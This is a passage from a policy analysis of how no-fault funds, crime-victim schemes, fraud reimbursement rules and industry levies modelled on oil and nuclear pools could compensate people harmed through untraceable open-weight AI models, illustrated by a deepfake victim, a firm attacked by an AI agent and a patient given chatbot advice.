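The fund would still need some way to decide whether AI caused the harm. A presumption of causation works well when an injury rarely has another cause, as when a shoulder seizes up the day after an injection. A realistic fake sexual image probably also qualifies, since few people now make them by hand. The patient has a decent case too, because he can show that he followed the chatbot's advice and collapsed soon afterwards. But he already had a heart condition, so the fund might argue that he would have collapsed anyway.

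The architects in case B would be much harder to cover. Suppose 1,000 small firms lose their files to intruders in a year, and AI agents are responsible for 50 of the attacks. If the fund presumes that an agent was responsible, it will also pay the 950 firms that no agent attacked. If it demands proof, most of the 50 will get nothing because their logs aren't good enough. Adding autism to the vaccine table would create the same problem, because a presumption becomes very expensive when the harm is common and the listed cause is rare.

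The two cases also differ morally. Governments ask parents to vaccinate their children partly to protect other people's children, so it seems fair for everyone to help the few who are injured. Nobody asked the teacher to put up with fake images for the public good. Her case is somewhat similar, because society gains from open-weight models while she bears some of the harm, but a particular person chose to hurt her, which is not true of a vaccine injury.

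An AI scheme should therefore never protect the person who misused the model. The VICP's waiver covers only those who made or gave the vaccine. A similar waiver for AI could cover the developer while leaving the teacher free to sue the stranger. The fund could also seek repayment from him if the police found him.

### Should developers get immunity for paying?

Supporters of a bargain can argue that most victims would give up little. If the teacher had a 5% chance of winning $35,000 from a developer, her claim would be worth $1,750, which would barely pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time. A fund that paid her $20,000 to give up that claim would leave her better off. The developer would know its costs in advance. A small company or a university might gain most, because defending even a weak lawsuit can cost more than it has. Developers are also more likely to accept a levy if they get something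 in return.

Supporters can add that immunity can be partial. Vaccine claimants can refuse an award and sue, and a law for AI could make that easier than the 1986 Act does. It could also deny immunity to developers that were reckless or hid test results.

The first argument against immunity is that it would hurt victims with strong claims. If an expert found that the base model nearly always gave the dangerous advice the patient received, the patient might win his full $250,000 from the developer in court. A scheme that paid him $100,000 and barred the lawsuit would leave him $150,000 worse off, and it would protect a developer that had probably done something wrong.

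Immunity from lawsuits would also remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to be careful. Regulators must approve a vaccine before its maker can sell it, and they keep monitoring it afterwards, whereas a developer can usually publish weights without anyone's approval. If a developer pays a flat levy and nobody can sue it, compensation costs give it no reason to filter its training data.

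Another danger is that the immunity lasts but the compensation becomes inadequate. The VICP's $250,000 limits have not changed since the 1980s, and would be roughly $750,000 today if adjusted for inflation. The CICP is a worse example, because makers of COVID-19 vaccines have almost complete protection from lawsuits, yet the programme had found only 109 of 7,407 decided COVID-19 claims eligible by June 2026. Victims of open-weight AI could easily end up in the same position if a legislature passed the immunity first and left an agency to work out the payments.

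In 1986, vaccine makers were losing money to lawsuits and threatening to leave the market, so immunity was worth a lot to them. Developers of open-weight models have little reason to pay for immunity, because they would probably win most cases that victims of untraceable models could bring today. Strict liability could change that if states adopted it, but it could also affect whether developers release weights at all. Until then, a legislature that offered immunity would give up victims' few good claims and get little in return.

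The British approach avoids much of this difficulty because claimants there keep the right to sue. An AI fund could do the same and have courts subtract its payment from any damages, so that nobody is paid twice. If the fund paid the patient $100,000 and he later won $250,000 from the developer, the developer would owe him the other $150,000. Developers would prefer immunity, but they would still face fewer lawsuits than without a fund, since most people with small losses would take the fund's money and not sue.

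## Funds for victims of unknown criminals and fraudsters

Vaccine schemes cover accidental injuries, but someone hurt the teacher in case A on purpose. Governments have compensated victims of deliberate crime since the 1960s, through schemes designed for cases where the offender may be missing or penniless.

These schemes also compensate victims regardless of which tool the offender used. A man stabbed in the street doesn't have to find out who made the knife. A similar fund for AI victims could therefore do without ancestry tests and watermarks, and often it wouldn't even need to establish whether anyone had used AI. However, lawmakers designed these schemes mostly for victims of physical violence, and neither the teacher nor the architects were physically attacked.

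### Fines and taxes

Every US state has a compensation programme that reimburses crime victims for costs such as medical care, counselling, funerals and lost wages. In fiscal year 2025 these programmes paid 214,999 claims worth $403 million, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Knowledge Center for VOCA Administrators*. That is an average of less than $1,900 per claim.

The federal government later reimburses each state for 75% of what it paid out, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *2026 Crime Victims Fund Compensation and Assistance Allocations*. The money comes from the Crime Victims Fund, which is financed almost entirely by federal criminal fines. A few very large corporate fines make a big difference to its balance. In 2009, Pfizer alone agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (2025)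 shows the balance falling from $13.1 billion in 2017 to $1.0 billion in 2023. By September 2026 it was back above $2.5 billion. Most of the cuts fell on grants to organisations that help victims. California's fell from $396.6 million in 2018 to $87.1 million in 2024. Payments to individuals are safer because the government calculates the states' compensation grants first.

Fines would be a poor way to finance a fund just for AI victims, since offenders whom nobody can find don't pay any. The American fund works because a drug company's fine can pay a mugging victim's dentist. (Settlements with technology companies are another possible source, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) would spend those on education, research and enforcement.)

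In the Netherlands, taxpayers cover most of the cost. The Schadefonds Geweldsmisdrijven, the national fund for victims of violent and sexual crimes, pays a fixed sum that depends on the injury. The fund's *Bent u slachtoffer van een geweldsmisdrijf of seksueel misdrijf?* (2025) lists six categories, from €1,000 to €35,000, and notes that the top amount is rare. Victims can claim even if nobody has stood trial, but they need evidence beyond their own word that the crime plausibly happened. This can be a police report or records from bodies such as social services or a women's refuge. Accepting alternatives to a police report would be useful in cases of online abuse. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that campaigns against such abuse, cites research in which only 4% of affected young people filed a police report.

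*Erkenning telt*, an evaluation of the fund by the consultancy Andersson Elffers Felix, reports that the fund approved 6,541 applications and refused 4,999 in 2024. The average award was €4,000 and the average wait was 14 weeks. The fund paid out €25 million and recovered €1.9 million of it, about 8%, from compensation that victims later received. Running costs per euro paid out doubled in four years, from 30 cents to about 60 cents, mainly because the fund hired more staff and paid them more.

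The same office ran a temporary scheme for people who had suffered violence in youth care. Ministries expected about 2,000 applications, but more than 27,500 arrived. The office had to hire 75 temporary workers, stop phoning every applicant and send standard letters. But the legal test was much lighter than usual, and in 2023 running costs on temporary schemes were only about 11 cents per euro. A fund for AI victims could copy the light test. Its founders should expect their forecast of claims to be badly wrong, because nobody has a good count of the victims.

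### A charge on French insurance policies

France's fund for victims of terrorism and other crimes, the FGTI, collects a flat charge on property insurance contracts. The charge rose to €5.90 per contract in 2017, after a series of terrorist attacks. The people who pay it have no connection with the crimes, and it is added to their insurance bills because that is a convenient way to collect money. A homeowner in Lyon, for example, helps to compensate someone stabbed in Marseille.

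This would work without a register of AI users, which doesn't exist. The FGTI can also pay a victim who has never bought insurance, which an add-on to household policies can't.

The FGTI has struggled to keep up with its costs, though. It lost €210 million in 2024 and ended the year with liabilities exceeding its assets by €5.7 billion, according to the fund's report for that year, which the French MP Blanc quotes in *Soutenabilité financière et transparence dispositif d'indemnisation des victimes*. The fund's director said compensation costs were rising faster than income.

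The report also gives totals of €830.8 million paid to more than 113,000 victims and €125 million recovered from those responsible, or €15 for every €100 paid. These totals seem to include road accidents, since a hearing at the Assemblée nationale gave similar figures for the FGTI and its sister fund for motor victims combined. Either way, €15 is far more than the £4 per £100 that Britain's motor fund expects to recover. This is probably partly because the FGTI often advances damages that a court has already ordered a convicted offender to pay, so it knows whom to pursue. It would probably recover almost nothing from untraceable users of AI. Blanc, whose party is in opposition, complains that the fund doesn't publish how much of its money it will never recover.

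### Paroline and the fixed payment for abuse images

The closest precedent for the teacher's case is an American scheme for victims of child sexual abuse images. Once such images spread, thousands of strangers may view them, and hardly any of those viewers are identified.

Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse. Two showed a woman known in court as Amy, whose uncle had abused her as a child. She asked Paroline for about $3.4 million, her entire loss from the trade in images of her. He replied that he hadn't caused the loss, because she would have suffered just as much if he had never looked. If courts accepted that argument, every other viewer could make it too, and none of them would owe her anything.

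In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court majority wrote that it would be "nonsensical" if people hurt by many wrongdoers had no remedy while people hurt by one did. The Court held that each person convicted of possessing images of a victim's childhood sexual abuse should pay an amount that fits his relative role in the victim's losses, based on factors such as how many of the images he had and whether he passed them on.

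This was fair in principle but hard to use. If courts set a typical share at $5,000, Amy would need 680 convicted viewers, all able to pay, to recover her losses in full. The US Department of Justice's *Implementing the Child Pornography Victims Reserve* (2024) reports that few victims sought restitution after the ruling. Doing so meant following hundreds of cases around the country, almost always with a lawyer, and many victims hired psychologists and economists to prove their losses.

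Congress therefore passed the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*. A victim can now take a single fixed payment without proving losses. The payment started at $35,000 and rises with inflation, reaching $45,969 in 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defined Monetary Assistance Victims Reserve*. Convicted offenders finance it through special charges on top of their sentences, and lawyers can take at most 15% of it. The victim can still claim losses from individual offenders later, but courts subtract the payment from those losses.

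To qualify, she must have been under 18 when the image was made, and a federal court must have convicted somebody of trafficking in images of her, which here includes possessing them. She also must not have already collected more than the fixed amount from offenders.

The government took almost six years to issue the final rules. There appears to be no public count of recipients. The law limits spending to $10 million a year, enough for 217 people at the 2026 rate, and anyone after that waits until the next year.

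#### Do AI-generated images count?

If an AI-generated image shows no real child, no victim can claim. But the legal scholar Pfefferkorn explains that US law can treat a "morphed" image, such as a fake made from a real pupil's photograph, as a crime because it depicts an identifiable child. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld damages of $150,000 each for two girls after a lawyer edited innocent photographs of them into sexual images. So a pupil at the teacher's school would have a reasonable argument for the fixed payment if a court convicted someone over the images. No court seems to have decided such a claim yet.

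The teacher herself is too old for the payment. Congress could extend it to adults, but she would probably still get nothing because it requires a conviction.

Suppose 5,000 people have a child's images and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a federal conviction. The chance of at least one conviction is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Possessing a fake sexual image of an adult is generally legal, though, so in the teacher's case only the person who published it can be guilty. If the police have a 5% chance of catching him, 19 out of 20 victims like her would get nothing. A scheme for adults would have to accept weaker proof, as the Dutch fund does.

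### What the teacher and the architects would get

The teacher lost $35,000 and the architects lost $180,000. Existing crime-victim schemes would do very little for either of them.

| Scheme | Teacher (case A) | Architects (case B) |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's state programme | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Dutch fund | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| French fund | Possibly most of her loss | Almost certainly nothing |
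| US payment for abuse images | Nothing | Nothing |

Alabama's programme pays victims of violent crime for expenses due to personal injuries, according to the Alabama Crime Victims Compensation Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). These expenses include counselling and lost wages, so the programme would cover most of the teacher's bills if someone had assaulted her. A more generous state might count publishing the images as a qualifying crime, but even then, such programmes do not normally cover the cost of finding copies.

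The Dutch fund Schadefonds Geweldsmisdrijven excludes adult victims of sexual harassment and secret filming because it doesn't regard these as deliberate violent crimes (*Een tegemoetkoming aanvragen*, 2025). Making sexual images of a minor counts as child abuse, so a minor can apply. A 17-year-old pupil might therefore get money for a fake image while an 18-year-old classmate gets none. The fund does accept stalking, so the teacher could qualify if the stranger kept pursuing her. New rules took effect in January 2026, but none of the changes described in Rijksdienst Caribisch Nederland's *New policy manual and list of injuries* would make her eligible.

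Anonymous online offenders raise another problem, because the Dutch fund pays only for crimes that happened in the Netherlands. Nobody knows where the man who posted the images was when he posted them. A fund for AI victims should base eligibility on where the victim lives, so that someone like the teacher could qualify.

France would probably treat her best. French law compensates people in full for injuries from any crime, violent or not, if they were unable to work for at least a month. Publishing sexual deepfakes without consent has been a crime there since 2024. She lost $20,000 in pay, so she was presumably off work for more than a month, but she would need medical evidence that the images caused her absence.

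Some losses fall outside most of these schemes. If a school withdrew a victim's job offer after seeing the pictures, an American programme would normally pay nothing for the harm to her reputation, and nothing for her distress beyond the bills it caused. She could spend a fixed Dutch payment on anything, but the average award of €4,000 would be a small part of what she lost.

Business losses are even further from what these funds cover. The architects' claim equals about 96 average American awards, and a fund that accepted a few thousand such claims a year would soon spend more than all the state programmes combined. Governments have mostly left companies to insure themselves against crime.

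Victims whose offender is caught can also receive more compensation than equally injured victims whose offender is not. The Dutch justice ministry wants to divide public money more fairly between victims with and without a criminal trial, partly by raising the fund's payments for serious injuries (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). This would help victims of unknown attackers, but only if the fund covered their kind of harm.

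### Payment firms that reimburse fraud victims

British fraud victims get back much more of their money. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks a victim into making a bank transfer, for instance by imitating her son's voice on the phone. Banks often used to treat the loss as hers because she sent the money herself.

Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays her and then collects half from the firm that received the money. The bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse if she was extremely careless, though not if she was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

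The rule applies even if nobody finds the fraudster or works out whether the voice on the phone was fake. It also covers small charities and very small businesses, which should include an architects' practice with nine staff. If a criminal had used an open-weight voice model to imitate a supplier and tricked the practice into sending £20,000, the practice would get back at least £19,900. It gets nothing for its deleted files, because that loss didn't involve a payment.

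The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rule, reports that firms returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. About 301,500 of 438,300 claims were eligible, so the average repayment was just over £1,000 per eligible claim.

#### Did customers become careless?

The standard objection is moral hazard. If the bank always pays, people may stop checking whom they send money to.

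The regulator sees no sign that customers have become less careful, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for insufficient care. This is weak evidence because firms can reject a claim only for extreme carelessness, so customers could become considerably less careful without affecting the figure.

Total losses are a better measure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises an independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell by nearly 35,000. Some customers may have become less careful, but if so, better prevention by the firms more than offset this.

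Two things could make the improvement look larger than it is. Some fraudsters may have moved to cards or cryptocurrency, where the rule doesn't apply. The regulator had started publishing each firm's fraud record a year before the rule took effect, and bad publicity may have caused some of the improvement. Counts of claims don't settle the matter. The Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* treats a fall in claims as proof that firms were stopping more fraud, but the regulator's 2026 figures show an initial rise in claims over the first 13 months.

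#### What does it cost?

Firms repaid £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, and they presumably pass much of this on to customers. Banks objected to the expense before the rule began, and the regulator cut the planned limit from £415,000 to £85,000. But victims would otherwise have borne most of this loss themselves, so it isn't a new cost to society. The policy does add costs such as staff and software, and it delays some honest payments. The review concluded that the policy had produced a net benefit in its first year.

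It also found large gaps. Firms repaid 97% of the money in claims the scheme covered, but only 65% of all APP losses, up from 54% before. (The regulator's figure of 88% is lower partly because it counts amounts under the £100 deduction and over the limit as unpaid.) The regulator has scheduled a formal consultation for December 2026 on the remaining gaps.

### Who could play the bank's part for AI?

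The British rule makes a firm pay when that firm is able to stop the harm while it is happening. A bank sees the payment, knows the customer's habits and can ask her to wait, but the developer of the voice model sees none of this.

Splitting the bill between the victim's bank and the firm that received the money gives both a reason to prevent scams, but a weaker one than paying in full would. Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to scams, all of it eligible for reimbursement, and the bank pays half. Software that prevented half of the scams would save the bank £2.5 million. The bank would buy it for £2 million but not for £3 million, even though it would prevent £5 million of losses. The advantage of splitting the bill is that the receiving firm has a reason to find out whether its new customer is a fraudster, which the victim's bank can't easily do.

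The platform that shows the images is the nearest thing to a bank in the teacher's case. American platforms already have to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. A law could also require a platform that misses the deadline to pay the victim $5,000. If the teacher reported the images to four platforms and one ignored her, she would get $5,000 even if nobody found the man who posted them. The other three would have a good reason to keep answering reports on time.

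She would still be $30,000 short, and an anonymous forum abroad would ignore the law. Platforms might also delete lawful pictures to avoid the penalty, much as a cautious bank delays legitimate payments. That risk grows with the size of the penalty, so a penalty large enough to compensate her fully is probably too high.

The architects have no such firm to turn to. If the agent ran on rented computers, the cloud company might have been able to notice the attack and stop it. If it ran on a home computer, the only other companies involved were internet providers, which could not read most of the traffic they carried.

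## Levy designs: who pays, on what basis and how much

When no bank or platform is close enough to the harm to pay for it, as in the architects' case, a government can charge a whole industry instead. It has to decide which companies pay, what measure to use to divide the bill, and how high to set the rate. It also has to decide whether to collect before or after the losses, and what happens to victims if the money runs out.

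Motor funds and the US vaccine programme levy charges on insurance policies and vaccine doses, which are easy to count. Oil and nuclear power are closer to AI in one respect, because a single accident can cost more than the company responsible can pay.

### Oil that arrives by sea

A tanker may belong to a company in one country, fly the flag of another and carry oil for a third. Under an international treaty, the ship's owner pays first for a spill, up to a limit, even if nobody was careless. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay when the damage exceeds that limit, or when the owner isn't liable or can't pay. According to their 2025 annual report, the Funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents in over 45 years, and up to $1 billion in compensation is available. That maximum applies only in countries that have joined a supplementary fund. In November 2025,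 33 countries belonged to the supplementary fund and 122 to the main fund, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

Companies that receive oil, rather than shipowners, finance the main oil pollution fund. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute, regardless of who owned the ship or where the oil came from (IOPC Funds, 2025). This avoids having to chase foreign shipowners, because a refinery has a fixed address.

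For 2025 the fund levied £8 million, or about half a penny per tonne of oil, for its general account, which covers running costs and roughly the first £4 million of claims from each incident. After a larger spill, the fund opens a separate account and charges companies by the oil they received in the year before the spill, so a company can't reduce its bill by shrinking its business afterwards. Three of these accounts required another £26.5 million by March 2026. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000 in total, or 2.4 pence per tonne.

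If a separate account has money left over, the fund returns it to the companies. The fund collected £118 million after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, and later returned £51.2 million. But payments can also continue for years, and in 2026 companies were still paying for a spill from 2018.

The fund also compensates victims who can't identify the tanker that spilled the oil, as long as they can show that the oil came from one. When tar washed up on Israel's beaches in 2021, the fund accepted it as a spill from an unknown ship, and it has since levied £7 million to cover the costs. A fund for AI victims could copy this rule and require the teacher in case A to show only that an AI model made the images.

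The main weakness is that the fund relies on governments to report who received oil and how much. IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026) says the fund's governing bodies have repeatedly expressed concern about states that fail to do so. Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies* reports that the fund's director can now send out bills based on estimates. Estimating how much AI a secretive company had trained or sold would be harder, because there are no physical shipments to count.

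### A tax on every barrel

Congress financed the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund with a tax of 9 cents per barrel. Refineries paid it on crude oil and importers on products such as petrol, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). EPA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund* explains that the fund can pay for clean-up and damage when the spiller is unknown or refuses to pay.

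The government then uses its right of recourse to recover the money from the spiller if it can. This makes a big difference when the spiller is rich. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), BP and other companies paid about $67 billion directly after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The fund could not have covered that amount because it can spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident.

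The tax expired at the end of 2025, and the IRS left it out of the petroleum tax rate for 2026. The fund can operate without the tax for some time because it held $9.6 billion in late 2024, and its interest that year exceeded its recent spending. The tax also lapsed from 1995 until 2006, by which time the balance had fallen to $485 million. A new AI fund would probably have to stop paying victims if its levy lapsed for even a year.

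The tax also had a gap in its definition of oil. In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands was not taxable, but the fund still covers spills of it. An AI levy could easily have a much larger gap. If lawmakers taxed "commercial AI services" but compensated victims of any AI model, the fund would cover harm from free models without collecting any tax on them.

### Paying after a nuclear accident

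American nuclear operators pay most of their share only after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, that comes to about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including the private insurance and a possible 5% surcharge.

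No reactor owner has ever had to pay into the shared layer. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and private insurance covered all of it. Owners have therefore kept the money they would otherwise have paid into a fund.

But victims might wait years for full payment, because an owner can't be made to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The money could also fall short. The eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, a standard policy for the shared layer, limits cover to the premiums insurers receive, plus any amount they have agreed to guarantee.

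If the $16.3 billion ran out, Congress would decide whether to provide more. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar accident in the United States is $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that without the Act, victims might get less money and wait longer for it.

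Charging companies after a loss suits nuclear power, with its 95 licensed reactors, better than AI. A developer could release weights in 2026 and go bankrupt before someone uses them to cause harm in 2031. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, add that collecting after a loss can worsen companies' financial difficulties. The nuclear approach might still work for a rare AI catastrophe, with a few very large companies sharing the cost. But people like the teacher will make claims every week, so a fund needs to already have the money to pay them.

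| | International oil funds | US oil fund | US nuclear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes a year by sea | Refineries and importers | Reactor owners |
| Rate | About 0.55p a tonne for 2025, plus charges for large spills | 9 cents a barrel until the end of 2025, then nothing | Up to $158 million per reactor, plus 5% |
| When | In advance for small claims, afterwards for large spills | In advance | After an accident that costs over $500 million |
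| Limit per incident | Up to about $1 billion | $1.5 billion | About $16.3 billion |
| If money runs out | Victims share what there is | Claims wait their turn | Congress decides |

### What could an AI levy measure?

Oil companies pay levies by the tonne or barrel, which makes some sense because more oil usually means more risk of a spill. AI has no equally good unit, but lawmakers have at least seven options.

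| Base | Can anyone measure it? | Who escapes | Link with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, mostly from developers' own records | Makers of small models, most fine-tuners | Weak for everyday harm, possibly better for catastrophes |
| Weight releases | Yes, on public sites | People who share files privately | Weak, since most releases hurt nobody |
| Downloads | Roughly, from hosting sites' logs | People who copy files from each other | Moderate, if the levy covers only risky kinds of model |
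| Revenue | Yes, from company accounts | Anyone who gives models away | Weak |
| Tokens | Yes, for hosted models | People who run models at home | Weak |
| Chips | Yes, from sales and customs records | Owners of older chips, smugglers | Very weak, though home users would pay |
| Cloud services | Yes, from invoices | Home users, companies with their own data centres | Weak |

A levy could be based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This appeals to people worried about catastrophes because the most capable models tend to need the most compute. But it could charge developers very little for the image models that produce most deepfakes. At $1 million for every 10²⁵ operations, the developer of a large language model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would pay $30 million, while the developer of an image model that took 5 × 10²² would pay $5,000.

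A fixed rate also ignores how careful the developer was. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes this criticism of the fees American nuclear plants used to pay for government cover. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could reduce them by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

Charging a flat fee for each release would be simple, but a model that translates Welsh would incur the same fee as one that makes fake nude images of real people. It would also be expensive for hobbyists, who upload many of the 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face.

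Downloads are closer to actual use. The Oxford researchers counted about 14.9 million downloads of deepfake models in just over two years, so a charge of 10 cents each would have raised about $1.5 million. Raising $105 million a year from the same models would take about $15 per download. At that price, people would share copies privately, and the fund would lose its income and its evidence of which models were popular.

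Revenue, tokens and cloud bills are better bases for raising money because companies already record them. Hosted services, for example, often charge by the token. But a token levy would need a separate rule for images, and nobody counts the tokens that a model produces on a home computer.

A chip levy has the advantage of reaching people who run models at home, because they have to buy hardware. If AI and graphics chips worth $500 billion were sold in a year, a levy of 0.021% would raise $105 million, and the buyer of a $2,000 graphics card would pay an extra 42 cents. But most buyers of graphics cards would be gamers, designers and others who have done nothing wrong.

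Revenue is probably the best starting point for a levy meant mainly to pay victims, because it's hard to hide and rises with the industry's ability to pay. It's a better base than profit because the leading specialist AI companies were not profitable in 2026, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). However, a levy on revenue is a poor way to charge the people responsible for the harm.

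### A budget for 20,000 claims

Suppose a fund expects 20,000 successful claims a year and pays $5,000 for each. It spends another 10% on administration and recovers $5 million from wrongdoers.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments to victims | $100 million |
| Administration | $10 million |
| Less money recovered | −$5 million |
| **Levy needed** | **$105 million** |

If the companies required to contribute have combined AI revenue of $100 billion a year, the rate is $105 million ÷ $100 billion, or 0.105%. A company with $20 billion in AI revenue would pay $21 million. If it passed on the whole cost, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay about 2 cents more a month.

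All of these figures are invented, and the number of claims is the least certain. The Dutch scheme for people who suffered violence in youth care received nearly 14 times as many applications as expected. If the same happened here, and the other items grew in proportion, the levy would rise to $1.47 billion, or 1.47% of revenue. Administrative costs are easier to predict, but they can also exceed 10%. The main Dutch crime fund spends about 60 cents on administration for every euro it pays out, and at that rate the levy would be $155 million.

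The estimate of $5 million in recoveries may also be optimistic. It assumes that the fund gets back 5% of what it pays out, slightly more than the share Britain's motor fund expects to recover from at-fault drivers.

The fund should also build up a reserve. If it collected an extra $105 million in its first year, that year's rate would be 0.21%, and the fund could then survive a bad year or a delay in collecting the levy.

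Suppose the fund has no savings and 30,000 people make successful claims, with administration and recoveries rising in proportion. It needs $157.5 million but has collected only $105 million. It could share out the money, as the international oil funds do, and pay everyone $3,250. It could pay claims in the order it decided them, which is the rule for the US oil fund according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §9509*. Then 19,500 people would get $5,000 and 10,500 would wait. Or it could borrow $52.5 million from the government and raise the next year's rate to about 0.16%, plus interest.

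Borrowing is the fairest of these options for victims, because no victim's compensation depends on how many other people were hurt that year. The government would take on some risk, but could limit it by capping the loan.

### Should closed-model companies pay for open-weight harm?

A levy on AI revenue would fall mostly on companies that sell access to closed models. If they earned $95 billion of the $100 billion in revenue, they would pay $99.75 million of the $105 million levy, even if open-weight models caused all 20,000 claims. Companies that earn money from open-weight models would pay the other $5.25 million, and people who give models away would pay nothing.

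Sellers of closed models could reasonably object to this levy. They already pay to monitor their customers, and people harmed with their models can often find out whom to sue. The levy would also make these sellers pay for harm done with a competitor's product, which the competitor may be giving away to take customers from them. And it would give the developers of open-weight models no reason to prevent that harm.

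The argument for charging closed-model companies is mainly practical. They have AI revenue to pay from, and the charge is very small. Other funds already collect from people who didn't cause the harm. Insured motorists pay for accidents caused by uninsured ones, and French homeowners help compensate stabbing victims. The line between closed-model and open-model companies is also less clear than it sounds, because some companies sell closed models and release open ones, and many closed-model companies have benefited from research that others published for free.

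If the levy is about 0.1% of revenue, paying victims quickly seems worth some unfairness to closed-model companies. A levy of 1.47% would be much harder to defend, and those companies would have a strong case for changing the formula. Lawmakers could reduce the unfairness from the start by letting the fund also pay victims of closed models when the user is untraceable, for instance because they used a stolen account.

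They could also split the bill. If ten large companies that release open weights paid half of the $105 million between them, each would owe $5.25 million on average, and the general levy would fall to about 0.05%. This would be fairer, but $5.25 million might affect some decisions to release weights.

### Free releases, volunteers and foreign developers

A levy on AI revenue might collect almost nothing from a social media company that earns $150 billion from advertising and gives its model away. Lawmakers could instead charge any company that releases a large model, and set the amount according to the revenue of its whole corporate group. The social media company would object that most of this revenue has nothing to do with AI, but it presumably expects the free model to help its main business.

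Volunteers are much harder to charge. The deepfake models in the Oxford study came from 2,804 accounts. Dividing $105 million equally among them would come to about $37,000 each, and many of the bills would go to people known only by a username. Even if a government could collect it, charging all uploaders that much would ruin harmless hobbyists. A fund should exempt volunteers and small companies, much as the oil funds exempt anyone who receives 150,000 tonnes of oil or less. Other contributors would then have to cover the harm from the exempt group's models.

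A government can charge a foreign developer on its sales to local customers, even if the developer has no office or assets in the country, as long as the government is willing to block or fine companies that don't pay. For free weights, it may be better to charge whoever receives the product, as the oil funds do, instead of the developer. Suppose a foreign laboratory gives away a model, and 50 American companies earn a total of $400 million by running it for customers. At a rate of 0.105%, those companies would pay a total of $420,000.

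The oil funds' approach works for companies but not for someone who downloads the same weights at home. A government could charge the hosting site, but the site may also be abroad, and there is no equivalent of a port where an inspector could stop the file.

An international treaty would help, because each country could then collect from its own companies. Governments agreed on one for oil spills, but only after the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 had polluted the coast of Cornwall. They have found it much harder to agree on a global carbon price for shipping. Talks at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that also set up the oil funds, ended without a deal on December 4, 2026 (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the opponents. A carbon price is meant to be high enough to change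 which fuel ships use, so a levy of 0.1% should meet less resistance. Even so, a fund that waited for a treaty might not pay anyone for many years, so it would make more sense for one country to start alone.

### Five proposals

Several scholars have proposed ways to pay for harm from AI, although none of them focuses on victims of untraceable open-weight models.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that repay customers when a bank fails. They would cover cases where victims can't win in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or where suing would be too expensive or complicated. AI companies in each sector would have to contribute in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Taxpayers and users would normally pay nothing. A victim who accepted the money would give up the right to sue.

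Their plan to organise funds by sector would suit a hospital's AI system better than the model in case A, which doesn't belong to any sector. They also suggest basing contributions partly on what victims could win in court. For open-weight models this could produce a very low charge, because most victims would lose.

Another proposal, published in 2024, would create a European fund for physical and psychological injuries from AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The provider of the system would pay, or the distributor if the provider was outside the EU. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. This deals sensibly with foreign developers when a European company distributes the product. But an ordinary image model probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the teacher would get nothing, and neither would the architects, because they weren't injured. The patient in case C would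 have the best chance, if the law treated his chatbot as a medical device.

Trout proposes that the US government insure against disasters too large for private insurance. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on how dangerous experts, including the developers' own, thought the model was.

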